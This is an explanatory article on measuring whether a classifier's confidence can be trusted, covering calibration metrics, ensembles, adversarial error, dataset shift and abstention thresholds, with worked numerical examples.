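# Measuring whether a classifier's uncertainty can be trusted: average confidence, adversarial error and resampled error

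## Confidence, ensembles and the three metrics

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam for an email. Most classifiers also output a probability for each label, which people use to decide what to do with the answer. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the example of a post office whose machine sorts letters by zip code and passes the uncertain ones to a human. This works only if the machine has low confidence on the letters it would get wrong. Three measurements help test this. They are the classifier's confidence on ordinary inputs, how badly an adversary can make it fail, and whether the failures persist when the models behind the predictions are replaced with a new set produced in the same way.

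### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one number per label, a score, which can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The classifier predicts "cat", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to the label it predicts, is 66.5%.

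Doubling all three scores leaves the order of the labels unchanged, so the prediction is still "cat", but the confidence rises to 86.7%. Accuracy depends only on which label scores highest, so it can't be used to tell which of the two confidence figures is better. Training tends to favour the larger one. As Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, the standard loss function rewards a network for pushing the probability of the recorded label towards 100%, so a network that already gets every training example right can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its scores.

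The problem is worst far from the training data. Gal and Ghahramani sketch a two-class problem in which all the training examples lie in a narrow interval. The fitted score keeps climbing outside the interval, where no examples constrain it, and softmax converts a very large score into a probability of practically 1. Many other curves would have fitted the examples equally well but taken very different values outside the interval, and a single network's output doesn't reflect those alternatives.

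### Uncertainty has no label

We can check a prediction against its label, but checking a confidence of 66.5% would require the true probability that a photograph like this one shows a cat, and the dataset contains only the word "cat". *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building artificial worlds in which the true probability is known exactly. In one of them, a hidden state determines whether a company defaults on its debts, and the model reads a memo that discloses only part of that state. Summing over the hidden states compatible with the memo gives the exact probability of default, which is 12.3% for one healthcare company.

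That company shows why a single outcome is weak evidence of which model is better. Suppose one model reports the exact probability of default, 12.3%, another reports 40%, and the company then defaults. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so the exact model has a loss of 2.10 and the wrong one only 0.92. The exact model's lower average loss, 0.37 against 0.56, shows up reliably only over many companies with the same memo, and outside a simulation there are rarely that many.

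Datasets of images with repeated human labels come closer to a true probability, because a 35 to 15 split among fifty people indicates how ambiguous an image is. Dai and colleagues point out that such figures are still estimates from a finite number of annotators and can depend on how the annotation was run. Without repeated labels, evaluators use a proxy. *Position* (2026), a critique of uncertainty estimates for language models, describes the usual one, which is that high uncertainty should go with wrong answers and low uncertainty with right ones. The three metrics are also proxies, since they use the available labels and don't compare a stated probability with a true one.

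### Ways of getting an ensemble

A single network is only one of those that would have fitted the data, so an obvious remedy is to use several. An ensemble is a collection of models, or of random draws of one model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Its prediction is the average of its members' probabilities.

The simplest method is to train the network several times. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained every network on the full training set and varied only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They recommended five networks by default. They also tried the bootstrap, in which each network trains on N examples drawn with replacement from the original N, but it made performance worse. Such a sample misses any given example with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, about 37%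 for large N, so each network trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. The bootstrap makes more sense for simpler models where training reaches the same best solution from any starting weights, because the variety then has to come from resampling the data.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of these methods, treats deep ensembles as the gold standard for quality. They require training five networks and running all five for every prediction.

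Dropout needs much less computation. It began as a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. It is normally turned off for prediction, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran each input through the network many times with different units missing, and averaged the results. This takes a single training run, and the passes can run in parallel. They proved that the procedure approximates a particular Bayesian model. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt that interpretation when someone has set the dropout rate by hand, because a distribution meant to represent what was learned from the data should depend on the data. They find it more plausible to view dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights.

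The Bayesian approach proper starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data, and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the training set $D$. The result is the posterior, $p(w \mid D)$, which says how plausible each setting of the weights is once the data are in. The prediction for an input $x$ averages over all of them, and in practice over $M$ random draws:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

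Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, so the draws come from approximations of varying accuracy. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves through the space of weights so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It is the most accurate method but very slow. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the posterior and puts a Gaussian there with the same curvature. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, compute-intensive reference runs have confirmed that the faster approximations often differ substantially from the real posterior.

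All of these methods involve randomness, so using the same one twice can produce two different ensembles. A second deep ensemble requires training five more models. A second dropout ensemble requires only new random masks, and because the training run stays the same, redrawing the masks changes the ensemble much less than retraining does. A second posterior ensemble requires only more draws from the posterior.

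### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

An ensemble's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons, and the average prediction alone does not distinguish them. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because the input does not determine the label. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) describes it using a classifier that has learned the true probabilities perfectly. This classifier would still make mistakes, because two patients with identical records can have different diseases, and more data of the same kind would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a classifier trained on a hundred photographs of dogs and one of a cat. It does badly on cats, and more photographs of cats would fix this.

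Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either, depending on the model and the features it receives. The simulated companies illustrate this: the hidden state determines every default, so the uncertainty is irreducible only for a reader who sees nothing but the memo. Aleatoric uncertainty is also easier to check, because repeated labels or a simulation can provide a target to compare estimates against. Valdenegro-Toro notes that epistemic uncertainty has no such target because it is a property of the model and its assumptions.

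The usual way to separate them numerically uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two labels, entropy is 0 bits when one of them has probability 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50/50. For an ensemble whose members predict $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and whose average is $\bar p$, the decomposition is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

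*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) justifies the middle term by arguing that fixing one model removes all doubt about which model is right, so any entropy left in its prediction must be aleatoric. Since the right model is unknown, one averages this entropy over the candidates. The last term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) defines as the drop in entropy from learning the weights. In practice, one computes it by subtraction. It is never negative, because the entropy of the averaged distribution is at least as high as the average entropy of the members.

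Take an ensemble of two. For some photograph the first member gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and the second gives "cat" 10% and "dog" 90%. The average is 50/50, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member alone has an entropy of

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 \text{ bits},$$

and so has their mean. The aleatoric part is therefore 0.469 bits and the epistemic part 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Had both members said 50/50, the average prediction would have been identical, with the whole bit aleatoric and the epistemic part zero.

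The epistemic term thus measures how much the members disagree on one input. If both members had given "dog" 90% for a picture of a cat, it would again have been zero. Models trained alike can share such a mistake, so it is disputed how well disagreement tracks epistemic uncertainty. An adversary who wants a confident wrong answer from an ensemble has to find inputs on which the members make the same mistake.

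### The three metrics

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, reported three numbers side by side for a range of classifiers. In general terms they are these:

- Average confidence is the mean confidence over held-out data, meaning labelled examples from the same source as the training data that played no part in training. Is the classifier sure on ordinary inputs?
- Adversarial error is the error rate on inputs that someone has chosen, from an allowed set, to make this particular classifier fail. Can it be made to fail?
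- Resampled error is the error rate of a freshly drawn ensemble on the inputs chosen to make an earlier ensemble fail. Does the failure belong to this draw, or to the whole training recipe?

Bekasov and Murray used a toy problem in which a classifier has to say which of two concentric spheres of different radii, in 500 dimensions, a point lies on. A point's position determines its label, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty and any justified doubt must be epistemic. The classifier was a logistic regression on the squared coordinates, trained on 1,000 points, and each ensemble had 1,000 members. Bekasov and Murray recorded probabilities rather than counting errors as in the definitions above. Their average confidence is the mean probability on the true label, which is nearly the same as the measure defined above when a model is almost always right. Their adversarial error is the highest probability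 on the wrong label found by searching the spheres, and their resampled error is the probability that a second ensemble puts on the wrong label at the points found for the first.

| Classifier | Average confidence | Adversarial error | Resampled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best-fitting model | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| MCMC draws from the posterior | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
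| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |

The single model erred on fewer than one held-out point in 100,000, but there were still points it misclassified with more than 99% confidence. Bootstrapping barely helped. Points that caused errors in one bootstrap ensemble caused almost equally bad errors in the next, so the weakness came from the method. The MCMC ensemble was close to undecided at its worst points. A second set of draws gave the wrong label a probability of only 0.205 at those points, which suggests that the search had partly exploited chance features of the first set.

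No single metric is a sufficient test. A binary classifier that answers 50% to everything is useless because it ignores its input, yet it never makes a confident error if the threshold below which it declines to answer is above 50%. A confident error is a wrong prediction with confidence above that threshold. Neither an adversary nor resampling the classifier can change this result. On data with equal numbers of each label, the classifier is even calibrated, meaning it is right as often as it claims to be.

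The Laplace approximation in the table is an unintended example of such a classifier. The training points can be separated perfectly, so many steep boundaries fit them equally well and the posterior is nearly flat around its peak. A Gaussian matched to that curvature is far too wide. The boundaries drawn from it differ so much that their predictions average to about 50% on every point, held-out or adversarial. The Laplace approximation beats MCMC if adversarial error is the only metric. The single model and the bootstrap ensemble do best on average confidence, but they are also the two that an adversary could fool almost completely.

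## Average confidence on held-out data

As a formula, the average confidence over held-out inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is

$$\bar c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i, \qquad c_i = \max_k p_k(x_i)$$

The formula contains no true labels, so the number alone isn't enough to judge whether the confidence is justified. Researchers compare it with accuracy to detect overconfidence, and read it on its own to see whether a cautious classifier is still useful.

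Average confidence can be compared with accuracy because it implies an expected number of errors. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports results for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network's average confidence on the 10,000 test images was 94.9%. If its confidences were right, it would make about 510 errors, give or take about 22 by chance. It made 887, so its accuracy was 91.1% and it was overconfident by 3.8 percentage points.

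Average confidence can also fall below accuracy. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six networks on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with a thousand classes, and found the three more recent ones underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of the images, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 9.4 points on average. If its confidence was always too low, it averaged about 77%. Hekler and colleagues list pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation among the possible causes, but did not separate their effects. Label smoothing, a common form of regularisation, sets the training target for the correct label at about 95% instead of 100%. A network that matches this target exactly will report about 95% confidence even on images it always classifies correctly.

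Extreme confidence is still common. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on stopping competitors from copying a model through its outputs, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for its well-trained CIFAR-10 networks. A calibrated classifier would err on fewer than one in 100,000 images at that confidence. A test set of 10,000 images is too small to confirm such a low error rate, although a single error would be strong evidence against it.

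The second use of average confidence doesn't involve accuracy. Lowering a classifier's confidence everywhere makes it safer, and the average on ordinary inputs shows how much confidence it loses there. In the experiment with the two spheres, an average of 0.501 was enough to rule out the Laplace approximation. Hein and colleagues used the metric to check a training method that lowers confidence on meaningless images. Average confidence on real photographs was 94.8% with the new method and 94.9% without it, so the method barely lowered confidence there. But a higher average is not always better. If fifty people split 35 to 15 over what an image shows, the right confidence is about 70%, and a classifier that reports 99% on many such images has a higher average only because it underestimates how ambiguous they are.

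### Three classifiers with the same averages

Suppose that classifiers A, B and C all have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.90.

- A reports 0.90 on every input.
- B reports 0.99 on half the inputs and is right on 81% of them. It reports 0.81 on the other half and is right on 99%.
- C uses the same two confidences, but is right 99% of the time when it reports 0.99 and 81% of the time when it reports 0.81.

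All three classifiers could even make identical predictions. If accuracy is 99% on an easy half of the inputs and 81% on a hard half, C's confidence matches the accuracy on each half, B's is 81% on the easy half and 99% on the hard half, and A's is the same on both. A post office that passed every letter with confidence below 0.90 to a human would pass on the hard letters if it used C, but the easy ones if it used B.

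| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Brier score on the predicted label | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.082 |
| Log loss on the predicted label | 0.325 | 0.554 | 0.271 |

The first two rows show the comparison that average confidence allows, and they are the same for all three classifiers. The classifiers differ in the other rows, where lower is better.

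### Calibration error and its bins

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy separately at each level of confidence. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into $B$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions $n_b$ in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

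For B this gives $0.5 \times |0.81 - 0.99| + 0.5 \times |0.99 - 0.81| = 0.18$. For A and C both terms are zero. The ECE adds absolute differences, whereas in the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy, overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another. The overall gap can therefore never exceed the ECE. A nonzero gap shows miscalibration if the sample is large enough to rule out chance, but the gap can be zero even when the ECE is 0.18, as with B. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, treats the comparison of overall averages as a calibration error with a single bin and calls it a crude measure.

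The choice of bins can greatly change the ECE of the same classifier. With ten equal-width bins, B's two confidences fall into different bins and its ECE is 0.18. With five, both fall into the bin from 0.8 to 1.0, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is zero.

Very narrow bins cause a different problem because they contain few predictions, which makes their accuracies noisy. Classifier A is perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy on a sample of 100 inputs will usually differ slightly from 90%, and its ECE averages about 0.024. If its confidences varied slightly around 0.90 and the same 100 inputs were spread evenly over ten narrow bins, the average ECE would be about 0.07. With 10,000 inputs in one bin, it would be 0.0024. Lane lists this among seven flaws of the metric because it makes calibration errors from test sets of different sizes hard to compare.

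In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues tested how much the number of bins affects conclusions. They ranked several recalibration methods on one CIFAR-10 network, using between 10 and 50 bins, and measured how well the rankings agreed (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The average agreement was 0.37 for bins of equal width and 0.59 for bins holding equal numbers of predictions. Equal-width bins do worse partly because most confidences are close to 1, so one or two bins determine nearly the whole result.

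In a review, Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics and says that researchers have proposed about ten new ones a year since a 2017 paper drew attention to miscalibrated networks. Some use bins, some score each prediction separately, and some fit a smooth curve of accuracy against confidence. Others avoid bins by sorting the predictions by confidence and comparing running totals. There are also metrics for object detectors, which must locate what they label. Many binned variants fix one flaw of ECE but introduce another. For example, bins with equal numbers of predictions have less bias, but they can be very wide where predictions are scarce and so miss variation inside them. A reported ECE is hard to interpret without the binning scheme and the size of the test set.

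### Proper scoring rules

A useless classifier, such as one that predicts 50% for every example in a balanced dataset, can have zero calibration error even when that error is measured perfectly. Classifier A has a milder form of the same weakness.

Proper scoring rules avoid this by scoring every prediction against its outcome. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each combination of reported probability and outcome, and it is proper if reporting the true probability minimises the expected penalty. The Brier score, which meteorologists introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the two. Suppose that a prediction is right with probability $q$ and the classifier reports $c$. The expected penalty is then

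$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The right-hand side is lowest at $c = q$. A better model could remove the first part of the loss, but the second part remains however good the confidence is. Log loss is also proper, but the absolute difference is not. When $q = 0.9$, honestly reporting 0.90 gives an expected absolute difference of $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, while reporting 1.00 gives only 0.10, so the measure rewards overconfidence.

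For A the Brier score is $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.090$. B scores 0.186 on the inputs where it reports 0.99, because nearly a fifth of those predictions are wrong and each wrong one scores almost 1. It scores 0.042 on the rest and 0.114 overall. C scores 0.010 and 0.154 on its two halves and 0.082 overall, which is better than A even though both are perfectly calibrated.

The reason becomes clear when one splits the score into three parts. Group the inputs by reported confidence and write $\overline{\mathrm{acc}}$ for the overall accuracy. Then

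$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_g - \mathrm{acc}_g)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_g - \overline{\mathrm{acc}})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(1-\overline{\mathrm{acc}})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
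| B | 0.0324 | 0.0081 | 0.0900 | 0.1143 |
| C | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0900 | 0.0819 |

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and a high value is good. B and C have equal resolution because both sort the inputs into the same easy and hard halves. Swapping B's two confidences would turn it into C. A cannot be corrected this way because it reports the same confidence for every input. B therefore has the worst score but is much easier to repair than A, which is calibrated, provided there is enough labelled data to measure how accurate B is at each confidence.

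Lane points out that splitting the Brier score into its three parts is informative only if several inputs share exactly the same confidence. Human forecasters often round to the nearest 10%, but a network almost never gives two inputs the same confidence. With one input per group, reliability equals the whole Brier score and the other two terms cancel. In practice, a useful split therefore requires grouping the confidences into bins again.

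The scores in these tables cover only the predicted label, so they compare classifiers fairly only when accuracy is equal. A classifier that guesses at random among a thousand labels and reports a confidence of 0.001 gets a score of about 0.001, far better than C's. The full Brier score prevents this by adding the squared errors over all the labels, which gives the guessing classifier 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 2. Many authors then divide by the number of labels, so published scores are not always on the same scale.

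The Brier score and log loss also differ in how they treat extreme confidence. When the confidence of a wrong prediction rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, its Brier score barely changes, from 0.98 to 1.00. Its log loss doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2, and grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. Log loss therefore suits applications in which a confident error is a disaster, but a few mislabelled test examples can dominate the average.

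Some evaluations depend only on the order of the confidences. In *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025) analyse the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, this chance is 0.50 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.75 for C.

### Groups whose errors cancel

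Classifier A's calibration error is zero, yet it is underconfident by nine points on the easy inputs and overconfident by nine on the hard ones. If the easy inputs came from one hospital and the hard ones from another, the classifier would be badly overconfident at the second hospital, and nobody could tell from the confidences alone. Lane describes a diagram that reveals such cases by splitting each confidence bin into two groups of inputs whose accuracies differ as much as possible. Making the diagram requires the inputs' features, which an evaluator may not have.

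The labels always provide one grouping. Nixon and colleagues compared ordinary ECE with a version that computes the error for each class separately and then averages the results. They applied both to histogram binning, a recalibration method that replaces each probability with the accuracy observed in its bin on validation data.

| ImageNet network | ECE | Class-by-class error |
|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 0.067 | 0.224 |
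| Histogram binning, all classes together | 0.015 | 0.181 |
| Histogram binning, each class separately | 0.083 | 0.156 |

Pooled binning removed more than three quarters of the miscalibration as measured by ECE, the usual metric, but less than a fifth as measured by the class-by-class metric. Separate binning did better than pooled binning on the class-by-class metric, but its ECE was worse than with no recalibration at all. This is partly because pooled binning directly adjusts the quantity that ECE measures, which almost guarantees it a good ECE.

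Calibration describes groups of predictions, not individual ones, however the predictions are grouped. Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025) point out in *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* that knowing that 70% of the predictions at confidence 0.7 are correct does not identify the 30% that will fail. When they recalibrated a classifier of virus particles for gene therapy, its accuracy rose only from 83.2% to 83.5%. Most of the practical benefit came from passing doubtful cases to people.

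### Shifted data

Held-out data come from the same source as the training data, but a classifier in use often receives different kinds of input. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a satellite may photograph farmland through cloud. Researchers call this dataset shift. They can easily compute average confidence on the new inputs without labels, but they need labels to measure accuracy, and without accuracy they can't tell whether confidence has fallen as far as it should.

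Temperature scaling, the usual fix for miscalibration, divides all of a classifier's scores by one constant, $T$, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. With $T = 2$, the cat photograph's scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 66.5% to 50.6% while the prediction stays the same.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. Calibration error was low on mildly distorted images but rose steeply with the intensity. Ensembles of ten separately trained networks were the best calibrated under strong distortion, and five networks were enough for most of the gain. Doubling the width of a single network did not bring the same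 benefit, so extra computing capacity does not explain the ensembles' advantage.

The networks in that study started out roughly calibrated or overconfident, and distortion made them more overconfident. Hekler and colleagues found a different pattern in newer networks. They compared three older networks (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three more recent ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on 97 variants of the ImageNet test set. Ninety-five of them were made by applying 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. The other two, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, contain real photographs. The makers of ImageNet-V2 collected new images by the original procedure, and the makers of ImageNet-A chose images because a ResNet misclassified them.

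On ImageNet-V2, calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. The newer networks' calibration improved because their accuracy fell closer to their average confidence. For example, suppose a network has an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 77%. If its accuracy drops nine points on new photographs and its confidence stays the same, the gap closes completely. The network is better calibrated on the harder images even though its confidence did not respond to the difficulty. Underconfidence on ordinary data can offset a drop in accuracy only up to about the size of the original gap.

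Temperature scaling reduces this underconfidence, and it cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016. But the added confidence is unwarranted on severely corrupted images, where temperature scaling could make calibration worse. EVA's calibration error at the two highest severities was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. Someone who had looked only at held-out data would not have seen this problem and would have applied temperature scaling.

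The advantage of the newer networks also did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the six architectures on photographs of skin lesions and found that corrupting the images raised the calibration error of all four, new and old. They attribute the earlier robustness mainly to pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs, which doctors rarely have.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of natural shifts, supports the general point that calibration on ordinary data and calibration on shifted data can conflict. The study covered 420 networks trained on eight tasks, including reading mammograms from unfamiliar scanners and recognising animals in new locations. For single networks, the most effective measure was adding irrelevant images to the data used for recalibration.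 Pictures of textures worked even for medical tasks, with about 10% as many of them as ordinary calibration images. This reduced calibration error on shifted data but increased it on ordinary data for several tasks, sometimes substantially.

Ensembles of three networks improved calibration on both ordinary and shifted data, but the texture pictures often made the ensembles' calibration worse. Recalibrating each network before averaging worked better on shifted data, while recalibrating the average usually worked better on ordinary data. An evaluator with only ordinary data would therefore tend to recalibrate the average, which is the worse choice for a new hospital.

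*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a satellite-image model with a calibration error of 0.400 under heavy cloud. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the error at 0.403. An output layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but its calibration error on clear images was three times as high, about 0.108 against 0.036. Which output layer is better depends on how often the fields are under cloud, which can't be estimated from clear held-out images.

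### Inputs far from the data

A shifted photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a classifier may also receive inputs that belong to none of its classes. Hein and colleagues proved that a large family of networks built from ReLU units can assign arbitrarily high confidence to such inputs. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

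Take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outward in a straight line, and because there are only finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the score for label $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability approaching 1. With two labels and a gap of $0.5\alpha$, the confidence is 62% at $\alpha = 1$, 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 20$. The theorem holds for almost every starting point, as long as no two labels have identical slopes in the final region. Temperature scaling only delays the effect. With $T = 2$, the same confidences occur roughly twice as far out.

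More training data of the same kind does not help either. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes small ReLU networks trained to fit $x^2$ between −3 and 3 on increasing numbers of examples. The error inside the interval fell almost tenfold as the bends in the fitted curve moved to better positions, but a ReLU network's output is always a straight line beyond the last bend.

Not all classifiers have this problem. In a radial basis function network, each unit's output approaches zero as the input gets farther from one training point. Far from all the training data, every score is therefore close to zero, and softmax gives each label nearly the same probability.

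Real images can't be scaled up forever because their pixel values have a limited range, so Hein and colleagues tested separately whether the problem occurs within that range. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training photographs or drawing pixels at random, then smoothing the result. One CIFAR-10 network had ordinary training. A second also trained on noise images, with equal probabilities for all ten labels as the target. For a third, they altered each noise image within a fixed limit to make the network as confident as possible, then trained it to be unsure about the altered image.

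| | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| Average confidence, CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs from 100 other classes | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

The lowest possible confidence with ten labels is 0.100. The three networks are practically indistinguishable on held-out data, but on noise the first has an average confidence of 0.825 and the other two average 0.100. The second network's low confidence on noise is not robust, since small changes to the noise raise it to 0.985. None of the training made a difference for photographs from a hundred other classes, which look much more like the training data than noise or house numbers do.

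The theorem also applies to the third network. Hein and colleagues scaled up random images until each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 45.3 for the one trained on altered noise.

*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to networks in which only some inputs, or even just one, grow without bound. It applies the result to classifiers that predict a patient's future condition from a brain scan and a point in time. The scan stays within its normal range, but as the date moves further ahead, the classifier can become fully confident in its prediction despite having no data for that date.

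Ensembles offer some protection, because members that disagree far from the data lower the average confidence. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles gave more spread-out predictions on unrelated images. But the members do not always disagree. Valdenegro-Toro ran a dropout classifier for handwritten digits on pictures of clothing, using the entropy of the averaged prediction to measure uncertainty. Predictions had very low entropy for some of the clothing and high entropy for some of the digits, so a threshold that rejected all the clothing would also have rejected many digits.

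## Abstention, coverage and confident errors

A post office that passes doubtful letters to a clerk needs a confidence threshold $\tau$. The machine answers when its confidence is at least $\tau$ and abstains otherwise. If the confidences are calibrated, the costs determine the threshold. Suppose a misdirected letter costs five times as much as having a clerk read one. The machine is wrong with probability $1-c$ at confidence $c$, so answering costs $5(1-c)$ on average and abstaining costs 1. Answering is therefore cheaper when $c$ is above 0.80. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) credits this approach to a 1957 paper on character recognition.

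Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, so it measures how many of them are confident errors. With $e_i = 1$ for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one,

$$\phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}$$

### Ten predictions

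The table lists ten predictions in order of confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk when the threshold equals that row's confidence.

| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.97 | right | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | wrong | 0.3 | 0.333 |
| 0.90 | right | 0.4 | 0.250 |
| 0.85 | right | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| 0.80 | right | 0.6 | 0.167 |
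| 0.75 | right | 0.7 | 0.143 |
| 0.65 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.250 |
| 0.60 | right | 0.9 | 0.222 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 1.0 | 0.300 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the classifier answers six times and makes one mistake. The mistake costs 5 and sending the other four letters to the clerk costs 4, for a total of 9. Answering everything would cost 15, and sending everything to the clerk would cost 10. A stricter threshold can increase the selective risk. Raising it to 0.95 doubles that risk, because the classifier then withholds three right answers but still gives the wrong one.

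Many users start from the risk they can accept. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports the highest coverage possible at a target risk. In the table, a target risk of 0.15 allows a coverage of 0.7.

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) summarises the curve in one number:

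$$\mathrm{AURC} = \int_0^1 R(\phi)\, d\phi$$

The AURC for the ten predictions is the average of the last column, 0.187, and lower is better. Abstaining at random would give an expected AURC of 0.30, because the expected risk would be 0.30 at every coverage. A perfect ordering would put the three errors last and score 0.065, so this classifier is about halfway between random and perfect.

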